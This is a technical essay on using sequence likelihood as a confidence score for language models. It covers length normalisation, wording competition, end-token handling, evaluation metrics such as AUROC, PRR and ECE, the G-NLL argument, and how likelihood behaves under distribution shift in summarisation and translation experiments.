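# Sequence likelihood as a measure of a language model's confidence on unfamiliar questions

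## What sequence likelihood is and what a confidence measure has to do

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. The models behind chatbots and coding assistants write an answer one small piece at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every piece that could come next. The sequence likelihood of an answer is the probability of the whole answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces. This takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes those probabilities as it writes. Researchers have long treated sequence likelihood as a measure of the model's confidence, taking a higher value as a sign that the answer is solid rather than a guess.

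A confidence score matters most where wrong answers are common, often on questions unlike those the model's developers prepared it for. In some experiments, sequence likelihood hardly changes when inputs differ mildly from the training data, and drops clearly only when they differ a great deal. How serious this problem is depends on some distinctions that papers in this area tend to blur. The first is what sequence likelihood is a probability of.

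### From tokens to a likelihood

The pieces are called tokens. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, describe them as words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A selection rule picks one, the program appends it, and the step repeats until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Write x for the prompt and y for an answer of T tokens. The chain rule of probability then gives

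$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before position t. This is the quantity that Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, call sequence probability. The name used from here on is answer likelihood.

Suppose someone asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, and the model writes "George", then "Eliot", then the end token, with invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The 0.8 is the probability of "Eliot" given that the model has already written "George". The product of the three is 0.684, so if we sampled many answers from the model, about 68 in 100 would be exactly this string. The product measures how likely the model is to write this answer, and calculating it doesn't depend on who actually wrote the book.

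The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers usually average the logarithms instead. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.051, and their average, called the length-normalised likelihood, is −0.127. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average, here 1.135. A perplexity of 1 would mean certainty at every step, and 2 would mean as much doubt per token as a fair coin toss. Some papers convert the average back to a scale from 0 to 1, as *TRACE* (2026) does in its list of standard confidence scores. In the example that gives 0.881, which is one divided by the perplexity.

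The per-token versions all rank answers in the same order, but whole-answer likelihood can rank them differently. An answer of ten tokens at 0.95 each has a likelihood of 0.599, below the 0.684 of "George Eliot", yet its perplexity of 1.053 is better. Because length alone can reverse the order of two answers, a paper that reports "likelihood" has to specify which version it uses.

The x in the formula includes the question, any instructions and the hidden formatting of a chat. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each model's answer fixed and recomputed its per-token likelihood after different lead-in text, using five open models and four question sets. The average score was 0.149 when the lead-in was little more than the bare question, and 0.732 when it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Likelihood therefore depends on the context as well as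 the answer, and two experiments that set up the context differently may not be measuring the same thing.

### The likelihood of the question is something else

A model can also score text that it did not write. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the question's tokens gives the question likelihood, p(x). Papers use "likelihood" and "perplexity" for both p(x) and the answer likelihood, p(y|x), although p(x) measures how ordinary the question looks and p(y|x) measures how strongly the model favours one answer.

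Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, showed how much input likelihood and answer likelihood can differ. They compared two scores for detecting text from outside a reference dataset. The first was the perplexity of the input under GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on the reference text. (Fine-tuning is a second, smaller round of training on a particular task or kind of text, after the broad first round, called pretraining.) The second was a classifier's maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of its top label. This corresponds to answer likelihood when the answer is a single label.

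They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.0. With film reviews as the reference and Yelp reviews of businesses as the out-of-distribution texts, input perplexity scored 0.987 and the classifier's confidence scored 0.575. When the out-of-distribution texts were news stories from categories absent from training, confidence did better, scoring 0.789 against 0.602 for input perplexity.

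The classifier was 94.4% accurate on the Yelp reviews and 93.8% accurate on the film reviews, so the 0.575 does not mean that it failed. Praise for a restaurant uses much the same words as praise for a film, and a confidence score should not fall when a change in the text does not make the classifier less accurate.

### Near shift, far shift and two senses of "unfamiliar"

Researchers say that inputs have shifted when they come from a different distribution than a reference set, usually the fine-tuning data. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC news articles. For that model, a CNN article is a near shift because it is still news but in a different house style, while a chat between friends is a far shift. The boundary between near and far is a matter of judgement,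 though Ren and colleagues supported theirs by counting shared word sequences.

The terms "near" and "far" describe the inputs and are little help in predicting how much accuracy a model will lose. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (June 2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues put one typo in each of 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a change most readers would call mild. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. Together with the Yelp result, this means that the size of a shift and the loss of accuracy have to be measured separately.

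"Unfamiliar" also has two meanings. A question may be unlike the fine-tuning data, or it may call for knowledge that the model lacks. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) write in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that models tend to produce nonsense on questions outside the fine-tuning distribution and plausible falsehoods on questions outside the pretraining distribution. A request for the biography of an obscure chemist, worded like every other biography request, is unfamiliar only in the second sense, while an easy sum in a strange format is unfamiliar only in the first. Kang and colleagues study missing knowledge, so they draw test questions from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data and grade each by how badly the pretrained model does on it after seeing a few examples. For trivia questions, they sample 12 answers and count the wrong ones.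 This is a sensible measure of how difficult a question is for the model, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge was absent from the training data.

It is much harder to show that material is absent from a model's training data. Pretraining corpora are enormous, and developers seldom describe them in enough detail to check. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 open-weight and open-source releases. Three met their criterion for reporting which domains the data came from, and two met their criterion for reporting its languages. None met the criterion for reporting overlap between training data and test sets, although some developers had published partial figures for selected benchmarks. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and training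 data was among the most opaque areas.

One way around this is to train a model on fully known data. Suresh and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter model from scratch on simple synthetic stories that should contain no typos, so that any typo was new to it. The drawback is that this is a toy model. Most work on larger models instead measures shift from the fine-tuning data, but text that is new relative to those data may well have appeared in pretraining. For this reason alone, some "shifted" inputs could be less unfamiliar to the model than their label suggests.

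### Uncertainty from the model and uncertainty from the question

An answer can have a low likelihood because of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or from language itself. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives an example of aleatoric uncertainty: "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." A model with perfect knowledge might split its probability evenly between Royalists and Parliamentarians. A model that does not know which of two answers to another question is correct might also split its probability evenly. In both cases the answer would have a likelihood of about 0.5, so the likelihood alone is not enough to distinguish ignorance from a question with two correct answers.

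The division is less firm than the names suggest. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls it a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its allowed inputs. For example, if someone asks the underspecified question "Who won the race?", more training won't reveal which race they mean, though they could easily clarify. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates out a third component, the expected gain from learning what the user meant.

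Ren and colleagues interpret output perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and an input's distance from the training data as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Under this interpretation, perplexity could stay flat on unfamiliar inputs. But the division seems too simple, and some evidence against it appears below.

### Three jobs for a confidence score

People ask at least three different things of a confidence score:

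- *Shift detection* asks whether an input comes from outside the reference distribution.
- *Error detection* asks whether the answer is wrong, which in practice means ranking right answers above wrong ones.
- *Calibration* asks for a number that one can take at face value, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

An invented example shows how these can differ. Three methods score four questions. Two are familiar and two are shifted, and each pair has one right answer and one wrong answer.

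| Method | Familiar, right | Familiar, wrong | Shifted, right | Shifted, wrong | AUROC, shift detection | AUROC, error detection | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Method A identifies every shifted question but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and Method B does the reverse. Method C is perfectly calibrated because half of the answers are right, but it can't be used to identify shifted questions or wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make the same point in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* with a model whose confidence is always 0.7 and whose answers are right 70% of the time.

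AUROC serves for the first two jobs, with different cases counted as positive. For shift detection, the positives are the shifted inputs, which a low likelihood is supposed to flag. For error detection, AUROC is the share of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank cases in the wrong order. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing that order has no effect, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes. This makes bad calibration easier to repair than bad ranking. Someone with labelled examples could map B's 0.95 to 1 and its 0.85 to 0, but no such remapping would help A find errors. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing the lead-in text raised the AUROC for error detection from 0.568 to 0.757 on average, so it must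 have changed the order of the answers' scores as well as any change it made to their scale.

The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, measures error detection in terms of what one gains by refusing to answer. Drop the most uncertain answers first and plot the average quality of those that remain. A useful score makes the curve rise, and an ideal one, which always drops the worst answer next, makes it rise fastest. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, define PRR as a ratio of two areas:

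$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the score's curve and random rejection}}{\text{area between the ideal curve and random rejection}}$$

PRR is 0 when answers are dropped at random, 1 when they are dropped in the ideal order, and negative when using the score leads to good answers being dropped first. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as with translations. Values from different papers may not be comparable, because *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) counts only the first 50% of rejections and *Why Don't You Know?* counts the first 75%.

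*Why Don't You Know?* bears on Ren and colleagues' reading of perplexity. Its dataset has 539 questions in each of three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. Averaged over five models, answer likelihood had a PRR of 0.580 on the single-answer questions, where missing knowledge was by design the only source of uncertainty. The PRR was 0.417 on the questions with several right answers, and 0.438 on the single-answer and vague questions combined. Likelihood detected errors best where the uncertainty was epistemic, so it evidently carries some information about missing knowledge, mixed with other things.

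For calibration the common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts N answers into bins by score and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average score there:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin m. For method B above, the answers at 0.95 are all right (a gap of 0.05) and those at 0.85 are all wrong (a gap of 0.85), so the ECE is 0.45. The result depends on how the bins are drawn, and the ECE can be zero even when the scores carry no information about individual answers, as with method C. A more basic problem with applying ECE to likelihoods is that it treats the score as a probability of being right. Kim and Kang point out that a token score need not be one, and the 0.684 for "George Eliot", for example, was the probability of a string.

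Developers publish little data on how well calibrated current models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from using a score to measure one thing and judging it by how well it measures another. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object for this reason to detecting distribution shift from a model's uncertainty, since familiar questions can be hard and unfamiliar ones easy.

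### The claim under examination

The claim that answer likelihood stays roughly flat under near shift and falls under far shift goes back to a summarisation experiment by Ren and colleagues. The perplexity of the generated summaries was a poor guide to whether an article came from the BBC or another publisher, but it separated BBC articles from forum posts and dialogue much better. Their model only wrote summaries, so applying the claim to question answering requires separate evidence.

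As worded, the claim is only about shift detection, and a likelihood that stays flat under shift is not necessarily a fault. Suppose a model is right on 80% of familiar questions, with an average confidence of 0.8. If it is also right on 80% of mildly shifted questions, its average confidence should stay at 0.8. If accuracy drops to 60% and confidence does not change, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and anyone who treats its confidence as the probability of being right will trust too many wrong answers. Even then, the score might rank right answers above wrong ones.

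## What an answer's likelihood contains besides confidence

Likelihood can rank answers badly even when the question is familiar, because it depends on how long the answer is and how many other ways there are to word it. Neither has much to do with whether the answer is right.

### Length

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a likelihood of 0.81 and a ten-token answer has a likelihood of 0.35, although the model was equally sure at every step. The longer answer is less likely because it has more points at which the model could have written something else. Using likelihood as a confidence score therefore penalises an answer for being a full sentence. Length normalisation fixes this case, since both answers average 0.9 per token.

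Normalising by length has its own problem: it overstates the model's confidence when most of the tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Suppose a model has to name a person. It gives the first token of the name a probability of 0.4 and each of the other four tokens a probability of 0.99. The whole name has a likelihood of 0.38, which is close to the model's confidence in its choice of person. The per-token likelihood is 0.83, and it would be higher for a longer name with equally predictable tokens.

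Both biases show up in practice. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and school maths problems and fitted straight lines to its uncertainty scores against output length. Whole-answer likelihood fell as outputs got longer, while perplexity made longer outputs look more certain. In translation, quality hardly varied with length, so both trends were spurious. But in maths, longer solutions were wrong more often, presumably because harder problems take more steps, and longer summaries were slightly better. Removing all effects of length from the scores would therefore discard some real information. Their correction subtracts the fitted trend from each score and, for maths and summarisation, adds back the trend in quality. The second step requires a set of graded answers.

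When a model chooses from a fixed list of labels, *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) proposes scoring only "decision tokens", the positions where more than one label is still possible. If the name above came from such a list and its first token settled the choice, only the 0.4 would count. Open-ended answers have no such list, so no token is strictly forced.

Experimental results are mixed on whether to normalise. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, tested six models and found that whole-answer likelihood had a higher AUROC for detecting errors than the normalised version in all 18 of their settings. When another language model graded the answers, the average AUROC over the six models was 0.720 for whole-answer likelihood against 0.713 for the normalised version on short phrases, and 0.617 against 0.547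 on full sentences. They suggest that averaging dilutes the few improbable tokens that carry most of the information, as in the example of the name. However, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, found that normalising helped on two of their three question sets, by as much as 0.037. The studies used different models and prompts, and their results don't justify treating either version as the right default.

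Some of the apparent success of whole-answer likelihood may also come from how researchers grade answers. Many studies count an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer, and some of these overlap measures give long answers lower scores. Long answers also tend to have lower likelihoods, so a long correct answer can get both a failing grade and a low likelihood, which the study then counts as a detected error. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight uncertainty methods under seven ways of grading. Answer length alone, used as the uncertainty score, was competitive under word-overlap grading but came last when a language model did the grading. Language-model graders also agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers. This is a reason for some suspicion of results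 based on word overlap, especially where they favour whole-answer likelihood.

### Wording

Likelihood measures the probability of an exact string, but someone who asks a question usually cares about the meaning. Suppose a model gives one meaning a total probability of 0.9, split over three phrasings at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The most likely phrasing has a likelihood of only 0.4. On another question, the answer might be a date with one natural form, to which the model gives 0.6, while the other 0.4 goes to different dates. Ranking the two answers by likelihood puts the date first, although the model's confidence in the other answer's meaning is much higher, at 0.9 compared with 0.6.

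Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this problem for multiple-choice questions. If "computer" is an option and "PC" is not, any probability that the model gives to "PC" is lost to the right option, and a wrong option can win. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the amount of competition as

$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \bigl( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \bigr)$$

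where ℓ runs over the options and $G_\ell$ is the set of all strings that mean the same as ℓ, including ℓ itself. An option with phrasings at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, of which only the first is on the list, contributes 0.5.

Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is to reweight each option by how likely it was to begin with in that kind of task, so that an option doesn't lose just because it is an uncommon expression. This improved the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on a range of multiple-choice datasets. However, the method requires a list of options to choose between, which a free-form answer doesn't have.

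In principle one could add up the probabilities of all the phrasings of an answer, but there are usually too many to find. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer but differ in every token. They also illustrate two opposite failures with a small Qwen model. On an opinion question, the model spread its probability over many phrasings of a single stance, so it looked uncertain when it wasn't. On a maths question, its sampled answers agreed but were wrong. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, helps with the first failure but not the second.

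### Where the answer ends

It is often unclear whether researchers include the end token when they multiply the token probabilities, as Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025) point out in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*. In their example, the question is where St. Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel are, and the model gives "vatican" a probability of 0.8. After that word, it gives 0.6 to ending the answer and 0.4 to continuing with "city", after which it always stops.

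| String | End token left out | End token included |
|---|---|---|
| "vatican" | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| "vatican city" | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.32 |

Without the end token, 0.8 is the probability that the answer begins with "vatican", including when it continues as "vatican city". The two figures in the middle column add up to 1.12, so they can't be the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers. Those in the right-hand column add up to 0.8, leaving 0.2 for all other answers.

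The mistake happens to be useful in this example because both strings name the same place, so 0.8 is the model's total probability for that meaning. But the same arithmetic would merge "Paris" with "Paris, Texas". Length normalisation also stops the scores from being probabilities. With the end token counted, it turns 0.48 and 0.32 into 0.69 and 0.68. This doesn't matter for ranking answers, but it does for working out how much probability is left for other answers.

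Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the leftover probability as an uncertainty score on 500 trivia questions. The score did about as well as an entropy estimate when they included the end token and didn't normalise, even with a single sampled answer. The conventional version, which leaves out the end token and normalises, was the worst method they tried, and it got much worse as they drew more samples. Because the two versions differ in both respects, the experiment doesn't show how much harm comes from leaving out the end token alone.

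### Tokens that have little to do with the question

Lin and colleagues consider the question "What did Neil Armstrong do on July 20, 1969?" A model might repeat the date and reply that Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin became the first people to land on the Moon. The likelihood of this reply includes the probability of repeating the date and of mentioning Aldrin. Neither detail matters much to whether the reply answers the question, though the date would matter most if the question were when the landing took place.

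Their method, contextualized sequence likelihood, gives more weight to the relevant tokens. It relies on attention heads, the components of a model that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. After the model has answered, the method shows it the question and answer again with a prompt asking whether the answer is correct. It ignores the verdict and records how much attention the last token of the prompt pays to each token of the answer. If $a_i$ is the attention on token i, the score is

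$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x), \qquad w_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_{j} a_j}$$

With equal weights, this would be ordinary length-normalised likelihood. Most attention heads don't help, because many of them probably handle things like grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore used 1,000 graded questions from each dataset to measure how well each head's weights separated right answers from wrong ones, then averaged the weights from the ten best heads.

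They tested three older open models (Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) on trivia questions, questions about a supplied passage (CoQA), and questions people had typed into Google (Natural Questions). They also compared their method with TokenSAR, an earlier scheme that weights each token by how much removing it changes the meaning (described in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, 2025). The table gives the AUROC for error detection, averaged over the three models.

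| Question set | Whole-answer likelihood | Length-normalised likelihood | TokenSAR | Contextualized sequence likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.901 |
| CoQA | 0.698 | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.728 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.721 | 0.730 | 0.761 |

The gains are consistent but mostly modest, and they depend partly on having graded examples of the right kind. When Lin and colleagues chose the heads on CoQA and used them on Natural Questions, the average was 0.736. This was still better than the 0.721 of length-normalised likelihood, but more than half of the improvement was lost. Reweighting also can't help if the model is confident but wrong about the relevant tokens.

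### Doubt about the question and doubt about the answer

Even if someone could correct for length, wording and irrelevant tokens, a low likelihood could still come from either ignorance or a question with several good answers, as with the English Civil War question. Combining likelihood with other uncertainty scores doesn't seem to solve this problem. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that such scores don't separate the two causes even in combination, and that a separate classifier trained to recognise ambiguous questions adds useful information.

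It is less clear how much damage this does. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) reports that current uncertainty estimators do well on unambiguous questions but perform close to randomly on ambiguous ones. *MAQA* (2024) found that AUROC dropped when questions called for several correct answers, but dropped much less on an existing set of ambiguous questions, most of which inherently require a single answer. Both results could hold if ambiguity harms the score only when the model divides its probability between the readings. If the model puts most of its probability on one reading, its answer can still have a high likelihood. Researchers usually test likelihood on sets of trivia questions, which favour it because most of the questions have one short answer.

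### The case for likelihood

Despite these problems, Aichberger and colleagues argue that plain likelihood is a principled measure of uncertainty if one uses the most likely answer and does not normalise for length. Their argument starts from proper scoring rules. A scoring rule penalises a probabilistic forecast based on what then happens, and it is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities.

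The model in use has parameters w, but the training data also leave other models plausible, with parameters w̃, each weighted by how well it fits the data. Suppose we draw an answer from model w and penalise model w̃ according to how poorly it predicted that answer. The total uncertainty is the average penalty over all the plausible models. Aichberger and colleagues split it into the penalty that model w would incur on its own answers, which they treat as aleatoric uncertainty, and the additional penalty due to differences between the models, which they treat as epistemic uncertainty.

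Researchers usually choose the logarithmic score, for which the penalty is the negative log-probability of the answer. The aleatoric part is then the entropy of the model's whole distribution over answers, and estimating it takes many samples. The zero-one score is cruder. Its penalty is 0 if the answer is the one that the forecast ranked first, and 1 otherwise. If ỹ* is the top answer of model w̃, then model w writes something else with probability 1 − p(ỹ* | x, w). Averaging over the plausible models, and writing y* for the top answer of model w, gives

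$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\bigl[1 - p(\tilde y^* \mid x, w)\bigr]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{1 - p(y^* \mid x, w)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{p(y^* \mid x, w) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\bigl[p(\tilde y^* \mid x, w)\bigr]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

(This equation follows directly from the standard form of the zero-one score used here, but doesn't strictly follow from the less common form that Aichberger and colleagues print.) The aleatoric part now depends on a single answer. Ranking questions by 1 − p(y* | x, w) gives the same order as ranking them by −log p(y* | x, w), the negative log-likelihood of the most likely answer.

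Finding the most likely answer exactly would mean searching an astronomical number of strings. Aichberger and colleagues use greedy decoding instead, which takes the most likely token at each step, and they call the result G-NLL:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. If the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, greedy decoding picks A. But if A has two equally likely continuations and B has only one, the greedy answer has a likelihood of 0.3, while the answer starting with B has 0.4. In tests on trivia questions, a wider search improved error detection only slightly, so this problem seems to matter little in practice.

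The main experiment covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three question sets, which were trivia, elementary maths and search-engine questions. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721 using one answer per question, while the best of five entropy-based methods had 0.707 using ten sampled answers. G-NLL came out ahead in 13 of 18 settings. The size of its lead depends on the grading, as one would expect from Santilli and colleagues' work. On short answers from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, G-NLL led the best entropy-based method by 0.020 with word-overlap grading and by 0.007 with a language model as the grader. G-NLL is therefore competitive and takes little compute, but neither it nor the other methods detected errors well in full-sentence answers, where its AUROC was between 0.562 and 0.649 depending on the model.

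Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, object that considering only the top answer can overlook other plausible ones. Their method also uses the probabilities of the next most likely answers, down to a threshold tuned on about 100 examples for each model and dataset. On trivia and science questions, it matched or beat the likelihood of the top answer for all five models tested. The largest gain was on trivia questions with Llama 2 13B, where AUROC rose from 0.684 to 0.802. But when the threshold is high enough, the method is equivalent to using the top answer's likelihood, so with tuning it had little chance of doing worse.

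One reply to this objection is that if a model's probabilities were accurate and each answer had only one wording, the top answer's likelihood would equal its chance of being right, and the alternatives would add nothing. Other answers do help, which suggests that at least one of these conditions fails. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that G-NLL ignores meaning. They define a version that uses the probability of the most likely meaning, which would be 0.9 in the earlier example with three phrasings, but computing it takes many samples and they leave it for future work.

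A more serious problem is that the model's probabilities may be inaccurate. In the derivation, the answers come from the model itself, so 1 − p(y* | x, w) is the probability that the model would write something other than its top answer. Interpreting this as the probability of a mistake requires assuming that the model's distribution is close to the true one. Aichberger and colleagues assume that the training text comes from a true distribution which some setting of the model's parameters could reproduce, and they describe this assumption as common and usually necessary. But training may not have found that setting, and if the training text is consistently mistaken, even a model that reproduced its distribution perfectly would assign high probability to wrong answers.

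The epistemic term is meant to measure the gap between the trained model and the true one, but G-NLL leaves it out because nobody can average over every plausible version of a model with billions of parameters. The omission can be large. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9. Half of the other plausible models agree, and half prefer a different answer, to which the first model gives a probability of 0.05. The total uncertainty is 1 − (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.525. Likelihood accounts for 0.1 of this and misses the other 0.425.

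Leaving out this term may do little harm on familiar questions. When the training data include many similar examples, models that fit those data about equally well should mostly agree on the answer. On questions far from the training data, models that fit equally well can still disagree. Even if a shift in the questions doesn't change which answers are right, the training data then provide less evidence about the right distribution, so there is less reason to think the model's own distribution is close to it.

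No one can list all the plausible models, but disagreement between a few existing models gives a rough substitute. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pooled several datasets and selected the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty. Even among these, models disagreed significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones. The experiment used an aleatoric score other than G-NLL, but the result is what one would expect if a model's certainty about its own answer leaves out part of the risk of error.

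## How likelihood changes as inputs move away from the training data

Only a few experiments support the idea that likelihood stays flat under mild shift and drops under large shift, and most of them used models that are now several generations old. Some measured the likelihood of the model's answers, while others measured the likelihood of text the researchers supplied, which changes quite differently when the material is unfamiliar.

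### News articles, forum posts and chats

In 2022, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model from Google, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles whose summaries are usually one sentence long. They used it to summarise texts from five other collections. The two near shifts were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Newsroom, which covers 38 news publications. The three far shifts were personal stories from a Reddit forum, discussions from other forums (ForumSum) and casual chats (SAMSum). They computed the perplexity of each summary the model wrote, so the experiment measures length-normalised answer likelihood.

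The AUROC column below shows how well perplexity separated each collection from BBC articles in the test set. The last two columns express the AUROC in practical terms, using a calculation explained after the table.

| Collection | Shift | AUROC | Shifted texts caught, with 5% false alarms | Alarms that are correct, if 1 text in 10 is shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | near | 0.424 | 3% | 6% |
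| Newsroom | near | 0.665 | 15% | 25% |
| ForumSum | far | 0.800 | 32% | 42% |
| SAMSum | far | 0.851 | 43% | 49% |
| Reddit stories | far | 0.909 | 60% | 57% |

Imagine that a publisher wants an alarm to go off when a summary's perplexity is suspiciously high, and sets the threshold so that 5% of BBC articles trigger it by mistake. To work out how many shifted texts the alarm would catch, assume that the scores for BBC articles and for shifted texts follow two normal distributions with the same spread, whose means are d standard deviations apart. Then

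$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{share caught} = \Phi(d - 1.645)$$

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and 1.645 is the point with 5% of the distribution above it. For Newsroom, an AUROC of 0.665 gives d = 0.60, so the alarm catches 15% of the articles. In a batch of 1,000 articles with 100 from Newsroom, it would go off for 15 of those 100 and for 45 of the 900 BBC articles, so only a quarter of the alarms would be correct. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the publisher would do better to pick articles at random, which would be right one time in ten.

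The near-shift results were only roughly flat. The AUROC of 0.424 means that the model was usually slightly *more* confident in its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than in its summaries of BBC articles. On Newsroom, confidence fell, but too little to be of much use. Both collections consist of news from other publishers, so knowing that a shift is "near" isn't enough to predict whether likelihood will rise or fall.

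Whether the model should have been less confident depends on how good its summaries were. Ren and colleagues paid people to rate 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was about 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN/Daily Mail, 2.3 for the Reddit stories and 1.9 for the SAMSum chats. Quality was a little lower on CNN/Daily Mail than on BBC articles, but the model was more confident. A common failure on CNN/Daily Mail was to summarise an entire article as "All images are copyrighted". On Reddit and SAMSum, the two far shifts, quality fell a lot and perplexity rose clearly, but many of the texts were still below the threshold in the example.

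Other scores based on token probabilities also gave weak results under near shift. Averaging the token probabilities instead of their logarithms gave AUROCs of 0.343 and 0.616 on the near shifts and between 0.715 and 0.877 on the far shifts. Averaging the perplexity over ten runs, each with random parts of the network switched off, took about ten times the computation. It raised the far-shift AUROCs to between 0.947 and 0.976, but the AUROC on CNN/Daily Mail, a near shift, was only 0.497. A score based on the model's internal representations of the same summaries did detect that shift, with an AUROC of 0.958.

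### A counterexample from translation

The pattern did not appear when Ren and colleagues ran a similar experiment on translation. They trained a small English-to-French model on WMT15, a standard collection of translated sentences, and tested it on nine other datasets. In the table, translation quality is the average BLEURT score, an automatic measure that runs from 0 to 1. For comparison, the model scored 0.674 on held-out sentences from its training distribution.

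| Test set | AUROC of output perplexity | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 0.570 | 0.731 |
| News discussions, 2015 (development set) | 0.496 | 0.664 |
| News discussions, 2015 (test set) | 0.494 | 0.671 |
| Law | 0.392 | 0.781 |
| Medicine | 0.363 | 0.643 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.491 |
| IT | 0.343 | 0.588 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.552 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.565 |

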